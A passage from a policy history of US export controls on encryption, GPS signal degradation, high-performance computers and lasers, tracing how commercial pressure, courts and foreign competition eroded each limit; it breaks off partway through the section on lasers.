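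In 1996, members of Congress began introducing bills to loosen the rules. The best known was the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act. The version Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced in 1999 would have allowed the export of a wide range of products after one fifteen-day review and barred the federal government from requiring key escrow. It would also have required officials to allow the export of strong encryption for civilian use if a foreign supplier already sold something comparable. The bill had 258 co-sponsors, more than half the House.

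By September five House committees had approved versions of the bill, but the Armed Services and Intelligence committees had rewritten theirs to keep strict controls. The House Rules Committee would have chosen which version reached the floor. Clinton had promised a veto, and overriding one takes 290 House votes when every member votes. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a separate bill from John McCain, which the administration also opposed.

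### September 1999

On September 16, 1999, before the House could vote, the administration gave the industry most of what it wanted. Companies could export encryption of any key length to private buyers after a single technical review, and they could also sell retail products to foreign governments, according to the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999). Exports to the seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism remained banned.

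After companies and privacy groups criticized the details, the final rule of January 14, 2000 went further. It defined retail products broadly, as those sold widely and in large volume without being customized for each user. The government had thirty days to review a product, and a company that heard nothing in that time could ship it. Programmers who posted free source code on the web only had to notify the Commerce Department. Telephone companies and internet providers owned by foreign governments could also buy many products.

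At the press conference a reporter asked whether the market and corporate pressure had caused the change. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said no, that the Defense Department had written the first draft, and he denied that the change was a relaxation (White House, *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, 1999). Officials who have just given up a position they defended for years have reason to make such denials. As recently as July, Attorney General Janet Reno had warned Congress about criminals using encryption.

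But Hamre reasonably pointed out that the Defense Department was the largest single user of computer networks and needed good security itself. It also wanted to save money by buying commercial software. As Diffie and Landau explain, companies would not build strong encryption into that software until they could sell it abroad. The NSA had also lost interest in key recovery as the proposals moved toward giving police access to one suspect's messages under a court order. The agency wanted to sift large volumes of foreign traffic secretly. The department's change of mind was probably real, but it owed much to commerce, because the military now depended on companies whose products it was holding back.

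In return, the review let the NSA examine each product before sale, and companies had to report where they had shipped anything with a key over 64 bits. Custom products still needed a license for sale to foreign governments. Asked why, the commerce secretary began an answer about foreign policy, and Hamre cut in, "Because we insisted on it." The administration asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI center to help investigators deal with encryption, and for a law protecting their methods from disclosure in court. Congress never passed that bill. Chalmers reported that the Defense Department had been promised $500 million for new surveillance methods, but no such figure appears in the transcript.

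### Courts, publication or customers

The lawsuits could in principle have ended the controls without the industry's help. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program online. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one, holding that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The judges thought the rules were too interlocked to separate source code from finished products, so a final victory might have ended the whole licensing system.

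That victory never came. The court withdrew its opinion on September 30, 1999, to rehear the case, and after the January rule appeared it sent the case back to the original judges. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code. Other courts had sided with the government. A Washington judge dismissed Karn's challenge in 1996, treating it as a foreign policy dispute that courts should leave alone. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website, lost in 1998 and won on appeal only in April 2000, after the rule had changed.

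When the administration acted, it faced one adverse appeals ruling, which it was already contesting. The ruling probably helped to free source code from the export limits, and the January rule went further on source code than the September plan. The ruling explains less well why the administration let companies sell finished products to foreign businesses, which the software companies had sought for seven years.

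By the mid-1990s, open publication had made PGP available to anyone, so the export limit could no longer keep strong encryption from a foreign spy or criminal who wanted it. An amateur had written the program without a commercial motive, and people could copy it across borders as often as they liked, as they now can AI models with open weights. But most people did not seek out a special program for their email. The limit still kept encryption weak in the browsers and office software they used, which remained useful to the NSA. Changing the limit required a government decision, and the companies' pressure mattered most in bringing that about.

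Jarvis and Martin reach a similar conclusion about key escrow. They argue that the industry's warning that it would stunt the global growth of American technology companies was decisive against it. More than twenty years after the events, they asked 55 people involved in the dispute for interviews, and just over a fifth accepted. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that those who took part may have wanted to defend their own record, and that some could not discuss classified matters.

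Some also credit presidential politics, since Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, doubted this was enough, because technology executives cared more about internet taxes and their liability for the year-2000 computer bug. He also noted that senators could have blocked the House bill with a filibuster. The bill still gave the administration a reason to act first, because a regulation is easier to tighten again than a law.

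The clearest evidence of competitive pressure came after the reversal. In June 2000 the European Union ended export controls on encryption among its members and ten other trading partners, including the United States. This would have put American companies at a disadvantage again, and on July 17 the Clinton administration adopted similar terms, dropping the license requirement for exports to the fifteen EU members and eight other countries. No American court had ordered the change, and the SAFE bill had stalled.

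### What remained

The American encryption export rules of 2000 still required review before sale, reporting afterward, and licenses for some sales to foreign governments and armies, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Products designed to protect national telephone and data networks did not count as retail. Those networks were the NSA's main targets, so the agency kept control of the sales that mattered most to it. The 40-bit limit had mainly affected private buyers, who could now get the encryption they wanted.

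The September 11 attacks tested the new policy within two years. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption a few weeks afterward, but neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he soon dropped the idea.

The old limits survived in software. In the 1990s programmers built "export-grade" settings into SSL, the system that secures web pages, so that an American server could communicate with a foreign browser limited to weak encryption. Browsers and servers start by agreeing on an encryption method that both support. After 2000 nobody needed the export settings, but many servers still accepted them.

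In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit RSA key, which browsers including Apple's Safari accepted because of a bug. RSA keys must be much longer than symmetric keys, such as those used in DES, to give the same protection. By Diffie and Landau's conversion, a 512-bit RSA key is weaker than a 64-bit symmetric key. An attacker could break a 512-bit RSA key in hours on rented computers for about $100, and could reuse the result because many servers kept the same key for long periods. The vulnerable sites included the NSA's public website.

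Logjam, an attack that a larger team published that May, exploited a weakness in the protocol itself rather than a bug in particular browsers. It forced a connection down to a 512-bit version of Diffie–Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key. Most of the servers that allowed this used one of a few standard prime numbers. After about a week of calculations for one prime, an attacker could break each connection that used it in about a minute. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites with secure connections were vulnerable at first. Browser makers then refused the short keys, fifteen years after American companies gained the right to export longer ones.

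## GPS: civilian users corrected the degraded signal until degrading it had little point

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites whose radio signals let a receiver calculate its position. The Defense Department spent more than $10 billion on it over two decades, according to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the RAND research institute for the White House. After Soviet pilots shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, President Reagan offered the signal free to civilians everywhere.

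GPS satellites broadcast to the whole world, so licensing could not keep anyone from receiving the signal. The military made the civilian signal less accurate. According to the trade magazine Aviation Today, it first called this accuracy denial, then renamed it Selective Availability when civilian use grew rapidly in the late 1980s.

### Finding a position from the time

Each satellite broadcasts the time on its own very accurate clock, along with data about its orbit. A receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal from 20,400 kilometers away takes about 0.068 seconds to arrive. A timing error of a billionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 30 centimeters.

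If the receiver had a perfect clock, its distances from three satellites would be enough to fix its position. But receivers have cheap clocks, and a clock that is wrong by a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 meters. Since the mistake is the same for every satellite, the receiver can treat it as one more unknown. For each satellite it has the equation

measured distance = true distance + c × b

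where c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's own clock. The true distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates, so there are four unknowns in all, and the receiver needs four satellites to solve for them.

All this depends on accurate satellite clocks and orbit data. Selective Availability altered both, in a coded pattern that only military receivers with secret keys could undo. Delaying a satellite's clock by 140 billionths of a second, for example, made the satellite seem 42 meters farther away. The errors kept changing, so a civilian could not quickly average them out by standing still. With Selective Availability on, civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 meters 95 percent of the time, and military receivers to about 21 meters, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). With it off, the civilian figure would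 have been about 30 meters or better.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

A harbor station can undo the degradation by a method called differential correction, because its exact position has been surveyed. Suppose that position puts the station 20,400,000 meters from a satellite, but its receiver measures 20,400,042. The extra 42 meters must be error, and the station broadcasts that figure by radio. A boat nearby measures 20,412,342 meters to the same satellite and subtracts 42 to get 20,412,300. The boat doesn't need the secret code, because it receives the same faulty signal as the station.

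The station does the same for every satellite in view. In this invented example, small errors remain because the boat is some way from the station and the corrections are a few seconds old.

| Satellite | Error at the station | Error at the boat | Left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +42 m | +43 m | +1 m |
| B | −17 m | −17 m | 0 m |
| C | +8 m | +9 m | +1 m |
| D | −31 m | −33 m | −2 m |

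Delay makes a correction less accurate because the deliberate error keeps changing. Stations broadcast each error's size and how fast it is changing, so a receiver can project it forward, and the projection goes wrong only when that speed changes. If the speed changes by 4 millimeters per second every second, the projected correction is wrong by 20 centimeters after ten seconds and by about 7 meters after a minute. With the degradation off, only the natural drift of the satellite's clock would matter, and the National Research Council calculated that a correction could be 22 minutes old before it was wrong by 20 centimeters.

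Distance matters because a satellite's signal reaches two widely separated receivers from different angles. A false clock reading affects both equally, but a false orbit does not. The remaining error is at most roughly the orbit error multiplied by the distance between the receivers and divided by the distance to the satellite. If the satellite is 100 meters from its reported position, the error is up to about half a meter for a boat 100 kilometers from the station and up to about 10 meters for one 2,000 kilometers away. Over long distances, the signals also pass through different parts of the atmosphere, which delay them by different amounts. Operators can reduce both problems by combining data from many stations and calculating a separate orbit correction for each satellite.

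### Who supplied the corrections

By 1995 commercial services such as Skyfix and Sercel covered most of the populated world, and some systems were accurate to nearly a meter. A surveyor using one of these systems could locate a point more precisely than a soldier with an ordinary military receiver.

Some of the other suppliers were American government agencies. The Coast Guard was building a network of radio beacons for ships, and the Army Corps of Engineers planned a system too. The Federal Aviation Administration was designing the Wide Area Augmentation System, with 24 ground stations that would send corrections to aircraft by satellite. The government was therefore paying both to put errors into the GPS signal and to correct them. The National Research Council found that the degradation made the aviation system more expensive and complicated. Frequent corrections also took up room on the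 aviation system's signal that could have carried safety information.

Ending the degradation would not put the correction companies out of business, because most of their customers needed accuracy about ten times better than an undegraded signal could give. One large company wrote on its website that "Accuracy is addictive," according to the government's *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* of May 2000. The degradation did more harm to people with only a cheap receiver. A car navigation system could be off by a block or two, which made it hard to tell which of two parallel highways the car was on.

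### The Gulf War and the studies of 1995

The military turned Selective Availability on in March 1990 and off again that September, as American forces gathered to fight Iraq. It had too few military receivers, so many of its troops carried civilian ones, which the degradation would have made less accurate. Turning the feature off also gave Iraq the undegraded signal, in the first war in which the degradation might have hindered an enemy. The military turned Selective Availability back on on July 1, 1991, after the war.

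The Defense Department still considered degrading the signal important. Its officials argued that an enemy would probably use the plain civilian signal, because differential correction took more effort and skill. If an enemy did use corrections, American forces could find the stations and destroy or jam them.

In 1995 a National Research Council committee argued that an enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also buy corrections or set up its own correction station. A station was small and cheap, took less than an hour to install, and could broadcast in short, weak bursts that were hard to detect. Russia's GLONASS satellites also offered an undegraded signal, though the system was in decline by 2000.

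The committee's best argument was that American forces would have to jam the civilian signal even if it stayed degraded, because an accuracy of 100 meters was enough for an enemy to attack a city with chemical weapons. Jamming would also block the corrections, and once the signal was jammed, its accuracy would no longer matter.

Jamming the civilian signal could leave American troops without either the civilian or the encrypted military signal, because their receivers usually picked up the civilian one first and used it to find the other. The committee thought manufacturers could solve this with existing technology, and that troops could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years. It wanted the degradation turned off immediately, with the president able to restore it during the next three years, after which the military would lose the ability to degrade the signal.

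The committee published its findings jointly with a National Academy of Public Administration panel chaired by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. The aviation reporter Ramon Lopez wrote that the two groups favored keeping GPS under Pentagon control but opposed letting the Pentagon degrade the signal. The groups also found that degrading the signal made foreign governments reluctant to rely on GPS.

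Pace and colleagues estimated that GPS could make missiles such as the Scud 20 to 25 percent more accurate, which was too little to matter, and that the degraded signal already provided most of the improvement. They worried more about cruise missiles, which an enemy could guide with corrected signals, perhaps within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. They judged the threat minor for the time being and advised the Pentagon to develop jammers for use in war zones.

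### From a ten-year promise to May 2000

Through a provision in the *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, Congress barred the Pentagon from degrading the signal after May 1, 1996, unless it submitted a plan for denying GPS to enemy forces without hindering civilians. The plan also had to include receivers that were harder to jam. The degradation continued after that date, so the Pentagon presumably submitted a plan.

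Five weeks before the deadline, Clinton approved a directive announcing that the government intended to end the degradation within a decade. The armed forces would have time to prepare, and from 2000 the president would decide each year whether to continue. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) also required the Pentagon to develop ways to prevent hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian use. The US GPS Industry Council, the manufacturers' association, said that foreign customers could now invest with confidence.

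In April 2000, in the first of the yearly reviews, Defense Secretary William Cohen recommended ending the degradation at once, though many in the industry had expected it to last until 2003 or 2004. Clinton agreed and announced the decision on May 1, and the Air Force set the deliberate error to zero that night. Soon afterward, tests in England with a receiver in a moving vehicle found an average error of 13.8 meters.

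By then GPS had more than 4 million users. The White House estimated the market for GPS applications at $8 billion and expected it to exceed $16 billion within three years, according to *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000).

### Customers, jammers and Galileo

In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited the benefits to civilian users, the minimal harm to national security expected in threat assessments, and the military's new ability to deny the signal in one region. Memos released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) show that officials gave much the same reasons in private. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, and Neal Lane, the science adviser, told Clinton that Defense Secretary William Cohen saw "minimal military utility" in degrading the signal and thought the benefits of better civilian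 GPS far outweighed it. Cohen's memo is almost entirely redacted, so his evidence on the threat remains secret.

Berger and Lane also gave a reason that Clinton left out of his statement. Europe was considering its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, and they wrote, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Europe built the system anyway, but the hope of discouraging it may help explain why the decision came in 2000 rather than a few years later. However, Berger and Lane raised this reason only after the military and civilian arguments, and the recommendation had come from the Defense Department.

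In 2000, people in the industry also speculated that Clinton wanted to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign or to influence an international conference on radio frequencies. Neither motive appears in the unredacted parts of the memos.

Commercial demand paid for correction services across much of the world and made the equipment cheap, so an enemy could easily get around the degradation. The government's question-and-answer sheet listed the spread of these services as a factor in the decision to end it. Demand also increased what civilians stood to gain from an undegraded signal. Clinton's staff told Berger and Lane that ending the degradation was "not risk-free" but that the huge benefits made the military risks acceptable.

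But demand explains the timing poorly. The National Research Council had made nearly the whole case for ending Selective Availability in 1995, and the government kept it for five more years. The market grew in that time, but the military had also demonstrated that it could block GPS in one region. Selective Availability could not be limited to a region, because it altered the clocks and data of satellites that served the whole world. It also only made an enemy's signal less accurate, whereas jamming could block the signal altogether. Jamming therefore allowed the Defense Department to support the change, which would end the restriction's effect on civilians outside a war zone. A government can sometimes give up a broad control more easily when it has a narrower one to replace it.

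The staff also wrote that enemy weapons guided by GPS "have not materialized as expected." Selective Availability is unlikely to be the reason, because a determined enemy could easily have corrected the degraded signal to be more accurate than the one the Pentagon was withholding. The feature probably did more to inconvenience hikers and drivers than to stop anyone building a guided weapon. The encryption limit had at least kept ordinary users' messages easier for the NSA to read, but the American military gained nothing from making GPS less accurate for ordinary users.

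### Giving up the switch

Clinton's order kept the option of restoring the degradation. Removing the feature from the satellites would have been expensive, and Berger and Lane thought it might be useful against an unexpected threat. Officials said they did not intend to use it again, but Aviation Today reported that designers of aviation systems would still have to include complex software to correct for the degradation, and that manufacturers would struggle to test that software when no satellite was broadcasting a degraded signal.

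On September 17, 2001, six days after the September 11 attacks, the board that managed GPS announced that the government still had no intention of degrading the civilian signal again. The United States gave similar assurances in March 2003, as it invaded Iraq.

In September 2007 President George W. Bush accepted the Defense Department's recommendation to stop buying satellites that could degrade the civilian signal, starting with the next generation, GPS III, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007). The military kept its own encrypted signal, as the National Research Council had advised in 1995. Encryption makes that signal harder to fake and lets American forces jam the civilian signal in a war zone while still using their own.

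## Computers: mass-market chips overtook one performance limit after another

The United States removed the error in the GPS signal in one night, but presidents raised the limits on computer exports in seven steps between 1993 and 2002. By the end, the speed at which a computer bound for China or Russia needed a license had risen nearly a thousandfold, according to *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

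Until the mid-1980s American companies needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. By then factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department let companies export machines such as the IBM PC-XT freely. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments, describes how the controls then came to center on supercomputers, which nuclear weapons designers and codebreakers used. Japan was the only serious foreign maker, and in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to control these machines together. At first they used a list of about ten models, which they replaced in 1991 with a numerical performance limit.

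### Scoring a computer

The number was "composite theoretical performance", a score in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) that CoCom had adopted the year before. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition. One on 64-bit numbers counted in full and one on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds. For a computer whose processors all share one memory, the score was

CTP = T₁ + 0.75 × (T₂ + T₃ + … + Tₙ)

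where T₁ is the top speed of the fastest arithmetic unit and the other terms are the speeds of the remaining units.

Intel's 550-megahertz Pentium III Xeon, a 1999 server chip, had two arithmetic units. Each could do two 32-bit operations per clock tick, so it scored 550 × 2 × 2/3, or 733 MTOPS. The first unit counted in full and the second at three-quarters, which gave the chip a score of 1,283. Each additional chip added 0.75 × (733 + 733), or 1,100. A server with eight chips scored 8,983, the figure that manufacturers gave GAO for *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999).

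The score left out how fast a chip could fetch data from memory, which often determines how fast a program runs. In December 1997 a group of officials, company representatives and academics found that machines' actual performance could differ from their scores by a factor of two.

### The limits

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could ship any computer to tier 1, chiefly Western Europe and Japan, without a license, and essentially none to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. The figures below are in MTOPS. The first two come from Goodman and colleagues, and the rest from GAO and the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers*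 (2002).

| Date | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 (no tiers yet) | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 (no tiers yet) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | none by 2002 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
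| January 2002 | none | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| 2006 | none | new measure | new measure |

The first two rows show the definition of a supercomputer, which brought strict security conditions. Ordinary computers needed a license at a much lower performance level. According to Wemple in Washington Monthly, that level was 12.5 MTOPS when Clinton took office, about the speed of a machine with Intel's 486 chip, and more than a third of the $30 billion in yearly computer exports fell under it. Officials raised the level to 67 in August 1993, when companies were already preparing to sell machines that reached 200 MTOPS. The industry protested, and a month later the White House announced a level of 500.

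Makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, had come to be classed as supercomputer companies. When Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limits because the company's products now exceeded them.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose the fastest desktop computer scores P, the limit is L, and desktop speeds double every two years. The desktop will reach the limit after

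2 × log₂(L / P) years.

A limit set at twice the speed of today's desktop lasts two years, and one set at eight times that speed lasts six. To last ten years, it must start at 32 times the desktop's speed, where it affects few buyers and perhaps few weapons programs. Doubling a limit adds two years, however high it already is. The same holds for any fixed threshold on a product that keeps improving, including those on AI chips. Larger machines cross any limit sooner. An eight-chip Xeon server scored seven times as high as a single chip, so it would do so about five and a half years before a desktop with one such chip.

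Apple's Power Mac G4, announced in August 1999, was an ordinary desktop computer popular with designers. Its Motorola chip scored 2,469 at 400 megahertz, above the limit of 2,000 for military buyers in tier 3. Apple's advertising boasted that the government had classed the computer as a weapon, but a civilian in China could buy one without a license because the civilian limit had just risen to 12,300. The seller still had to notify the government first, until the threshold for notification rose to 6,500 in January 2000.

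Japan had the same problem in the spring of 2000 with Sony's PlayStation 2. Japan's trade ministry put the console under export controls because its graphics hardware was fast enough that it might be useful for guiding missiles. Sony could still export the console with permission, and it went on sale in America and Europe that autumn.

Performance was doubling faster than every two years. Some chips scored about 200 in 1993, and the industry expected their successors to reach 6,100 by the fall of 2000, a doubling roughly every 17 months. The limit of 6,500 was 2.6 times the score of Apple's chip. At one doubling every two years, desktops should have needed nearly three years to reach it, but Intel nearly did so in one.

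### The Stanford study

Goodman and colleagues tried to replace haggling over limits with a method. They argued that a limit made sense only if some important military work required very fast computers, if hostile countries had the skills to do that work, and if governments could in practice control the machines. From these premises they derived a lower and an upper bound for the limit.

The lower bound was the speed below which controls could not work. It depended on the size of the machines, the number sold, the number of resellers and how easily a buyer could add processors. The researchers allowed two years after launch for a model to spread. In mid-1995 they put the bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

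The upper bound was the speed at which the next important group of military uses began. They found a group of weapons research uses starting at about 7,000 and a group of military operations uses starting at about 10,000, the latter including detailed battlefield weather forecasts and defense against missiles aimed at ships. A cautious government would set its limit near the lower bound and a more relaxed one near the upper.

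The researchers forecast that the lower bound would pass the first cluster by 1997 and the second around 1998, so a limit meant to protect those uses would stay useful for another two or three years. They suspected that most military uses were already possible on computers nobody could control, or would be by 2000, and they urged the government to review its limits every year.

The administration set the civilian limit for tier 3 at 7,000, as the study suggested, but set the military limit at 2,000, less than half the level the study considered controllable. *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) reports that officials could not explain to GAO where the 2,000 figure came from. The administration kept both limits for three and a half years.

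GAO mainly criticized the study for having no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had used a very loose criterion, writing that tracking became difficult once a company sold between 200 and several thousand machines. They had also called the cost of stopping leaks intolerable without estimating it. The departments had asked them to assess what hostile countries could do with the computers, but they covered only American uses. Goodman said this was because the government did not systematically collect the information.

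The criticism is fair, even though the researchers had only about three months. GAO's later figures for Intel machines also suggest that they expected performance to rise faster than it did. They had predicted that machines twice as fast as the eight-chip server that scored 8,983 would be beyond control by the end of 1999, but that server reached the market only that summer. They were still right about the direction, and no government department produced a better analysis.

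### Seventeen computers for a Russian weapons laboratory

The 1996 rules made exporters responsible for deciding whether a buyer was civilian or military. In China especially, companies often could not tell without intelligence that only the government had. The Commerce Department issued 42 licenses for fast computers in fiscal 1997, down from 395 in fiscal 1995.

Companies soon shipped fast computers to China and Russia without licenses, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

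Congress had already responded in November 1997. The defense authorization act for fiscal 1998 required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy department objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license. Officials also had to visit each of these computers after delivery. To raise the limits, the president had to send Congress a report covering foreign supply, all the military uses of the newly freed computers, and the effect of those uses on American security.

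Between that November and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 such computers for tier 3, including 1,924 for China. Only 141 had needed a license because of doubts about the buyer or the use, and 79 of those were for India, which had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The count covers only approvals, so it does not show how many sales the notice rule prevented or discouraged.

The visits achieved less. China refused them until June 1998, and by January 2002 American officials still had more than 700 to make there. A visitor could confirm that a computer was in the right place, but would have needed an expert and access to its internal records to learn what it had been calculating.

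The limits kept rising because Congress had asked the president to explain each increase but had not required him to get its approval. Each increase also raised the level at which exporters had to give notice. Congress was much stricter about satellites in 1998.

### What the White House told Congress

In his first report, in July 1999, Clinton conceded that the armed forces used computers of every speed and that no limit could exclude all military work, so the administration would control only what it could. It set the new limits for tier 3 at 6,500 and 12,300, just above the 6,250 and 12,251 that Intel expected servers with four and eight of its chips to reach in mid-2000. The law required an assessment of security risks, but the report instead discussed how much the American military depended on a healthy computer industry.

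GAO questioned the claim that eight-chip servers could not be controlled. The Defense Department said that companies would make millions of four-chip and eight-chip machines, but an industry study the department had used forecast about 550,000 four-chip machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-chip machines for 2000. Customers also had to go back to the manufacturer to add processors. The report had cited German and Japanese competitors, but their governments had similar controls. When GAO asked the Commerce Department to define "widely available" and "controllability", the department replied that the terms required judgment.

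American manufacturers told GAO in 1998 that they had lost no sales in tier 3 to foreign rivals. The Commerce Department dismissed foreign availability as an outdated Cold War idea, although its annual report that March had called it the key to setting limits. The department took availability to mean that buyers could get the machines somewhere, usually from an American source. Companies could sell chips of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in Russia and China, who could then build computers from them. The limit on computers eroded mainly because of American exports, rather than foreign products like those that had undermined the limit on encryption.

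GAO raised the same objection to Clinton's last increase, to 85,000 in January 2001, and The Register (2001) reported that the new Bush administration did not accept his reasons for it either. Within a year President Bush had more than doubled the limit.

The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, had asked for that increase in an August 2001 letter. The Bush administration's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips, rated at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies. When GAO contacted the companies in spring 2002, only Unisys was making such a server, and a market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. Commerce officials did no foreign availability study because, they said, the industry had made its case informally.

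### Lobbying or clusters

The best argument for giving up the limits came from clusters rather than 32-chip servers. Anyone can build a cluster by connecting ordinary computers with a fast network and dividing a calculation among them. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), GAO reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters that scored up to about 70,000, when the limit for tier 3 was 28,000. One research center in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security."

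A cluster was harder to run than to build, because its owners had to do by hand much of the scheduling and data handling that a manufacturer's software did automatically. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that clusters did not match a single fast computer. The State Department thought that clusters had still made control impossible. Both could be right, since the usefulness of a cluster depends largely on the buyer. A weapons laboratory with good programmers and a problem that divides easily could probably manage with a cluster, while a less capable laboratory would benefit greatly from a ready-made machine.

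GAO's two criticisms are in tension. If clusters had made a limit of 28,000 MTOPS ineffective, raising it did less harm than GAO's complaints about poor justification imply. Raising it could still have done some harm. In 2001 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, judged that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be significantly useful to China's weapons designers.

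Lobbying accounts for more of the later increases in the limit than of the earlier ones, although the companies had little immediate business at stake by then. Tier 3 took only 6 percent of American exports of fast computers between January 1996 and September 1997. In 2001 companies applied for just 16 licenses at 85,000 MTOPS or above and received 15. Defense officials recalled that the industry described China as the important long-term market and warned that foreign rivals would capture it. The prospect of much larger sales gave companies a reason to lobby even when the existing limit barely reduced their current sales.

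Faster chips and looser policy each raised the limit roughly thirtyfold. The limit of 195 was about the score of one of the fastest mass-market chips of 1993, and the limit of 190,000 was about the score of 32 chips in 2002, each some thirty times as fast. The rest of the increase came from officials' willingness to treat ever larger machines as ordinary goods, first with four chips, then eight, then 32. No government could have held the limit at 195 once a single chip exceeded it, whatever the companies wanted. But the government could have kept licensing 32-chip servers, which few companies made and few customers bought, and the industry persuaded it not to.

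When the United States raised its limit to 190,000, the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000, and for a time American companies could freely sell computers that their competitors needed licenses to export. The arrangement adopted the higher figure in December 2002. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced that companies could send computers up to that speed without a license to any country not under embargo or sanctions.

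In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS, a measure its own experts had called outdated for years, with weighted teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the accompanying report still did not fully meet the requirements of the 1998 act.

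## Lasers and satellite images: limits reset to what foreign sellers already offer

Officials raised the computer limits based largely on forecasts of what companies would soon be selling. For lasers and commercial satellite images, they more often moved the limits to match what buyers could already get, while keeping the controls in place.

### Why armies and factories want the same lasers

Export rules describe a laser mainly by its wavelength, power, pulse energy and beam quality. Wavelength determines which materials absorb the light. Glass absorbs very little near 1,550 nanometers (billionths of a meter), so fiber-optic cables carry light at that wavelength. The fluid in the eye absorbs the same light before it reaches the retina, which makes it safer to use in military rangefinders. The water in tissue strongly absorbs light near 1,900 nanometers, so surgeons can use that light to cut.

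More power lets a laser cut metal faster or put more light on a distant target. Some lasers store energy and release it in a pulse lasting a few billionths of a second, a technique called Q-switching. A tenth of a joule released in ten billionths of a second delivers 10 million watts. Clinics use such pulses to break up tattoo ink, and soldiers use them to measure distance by timing the reflection.

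Beam quality determines how small a spot the laser can make. The radius of the spot is

r = M² × λ × d / (π × w)

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance to the spot and w the radius of the beam as it leaves the lens. M² measures beam quality, and equals 1 for a perfect beam and more for a worse one. Take a laser at 1,064 nanometers, a common industrial wavelength. In a cutting machine with a beam 5 millimeters in radius, focused 10 centimeters away, a perfect beam makes a spot 0.007 millimeters in radius. If M² is 10, the spot is ten times wider and the power spreads over a hundred times the area. A soldier marking a target 2 kilometers away with a beam 1 centimeter in radius gets a spot of 7 centimeters with the perfect beam and 70 with the poor one. Both users want M² close to 1, so a limit on beam quality cannot tell them apart.

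### Three versions of Category XII

Category XII of the Munitions List covers lasers along with fire control, imaging and guidance equipment. The Obama administration rewrote it, among other categories, to move less sensitive items to the Commerce list. In May 2015 the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2015) proposed to sort lasers by technical limits, regardless of their intended use. It would have listed tunable semiconductor lasers above 1,400 nanometers and 1 watt, and some fixed-wavelength ones above 1,900 nanometers and 2 watts. Ordinary telecommunications lasers emit far less than a watt, but medical and industrial lasers could exceed these limits. The proposal also covered every laser rangefinder with a Q-switched pulse.

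The department conceded that some of its limits would "control items in normal commercial use." It asked companies for documented examples of actual rather than potential use, and for evidence that foreign sellers offered the same products.

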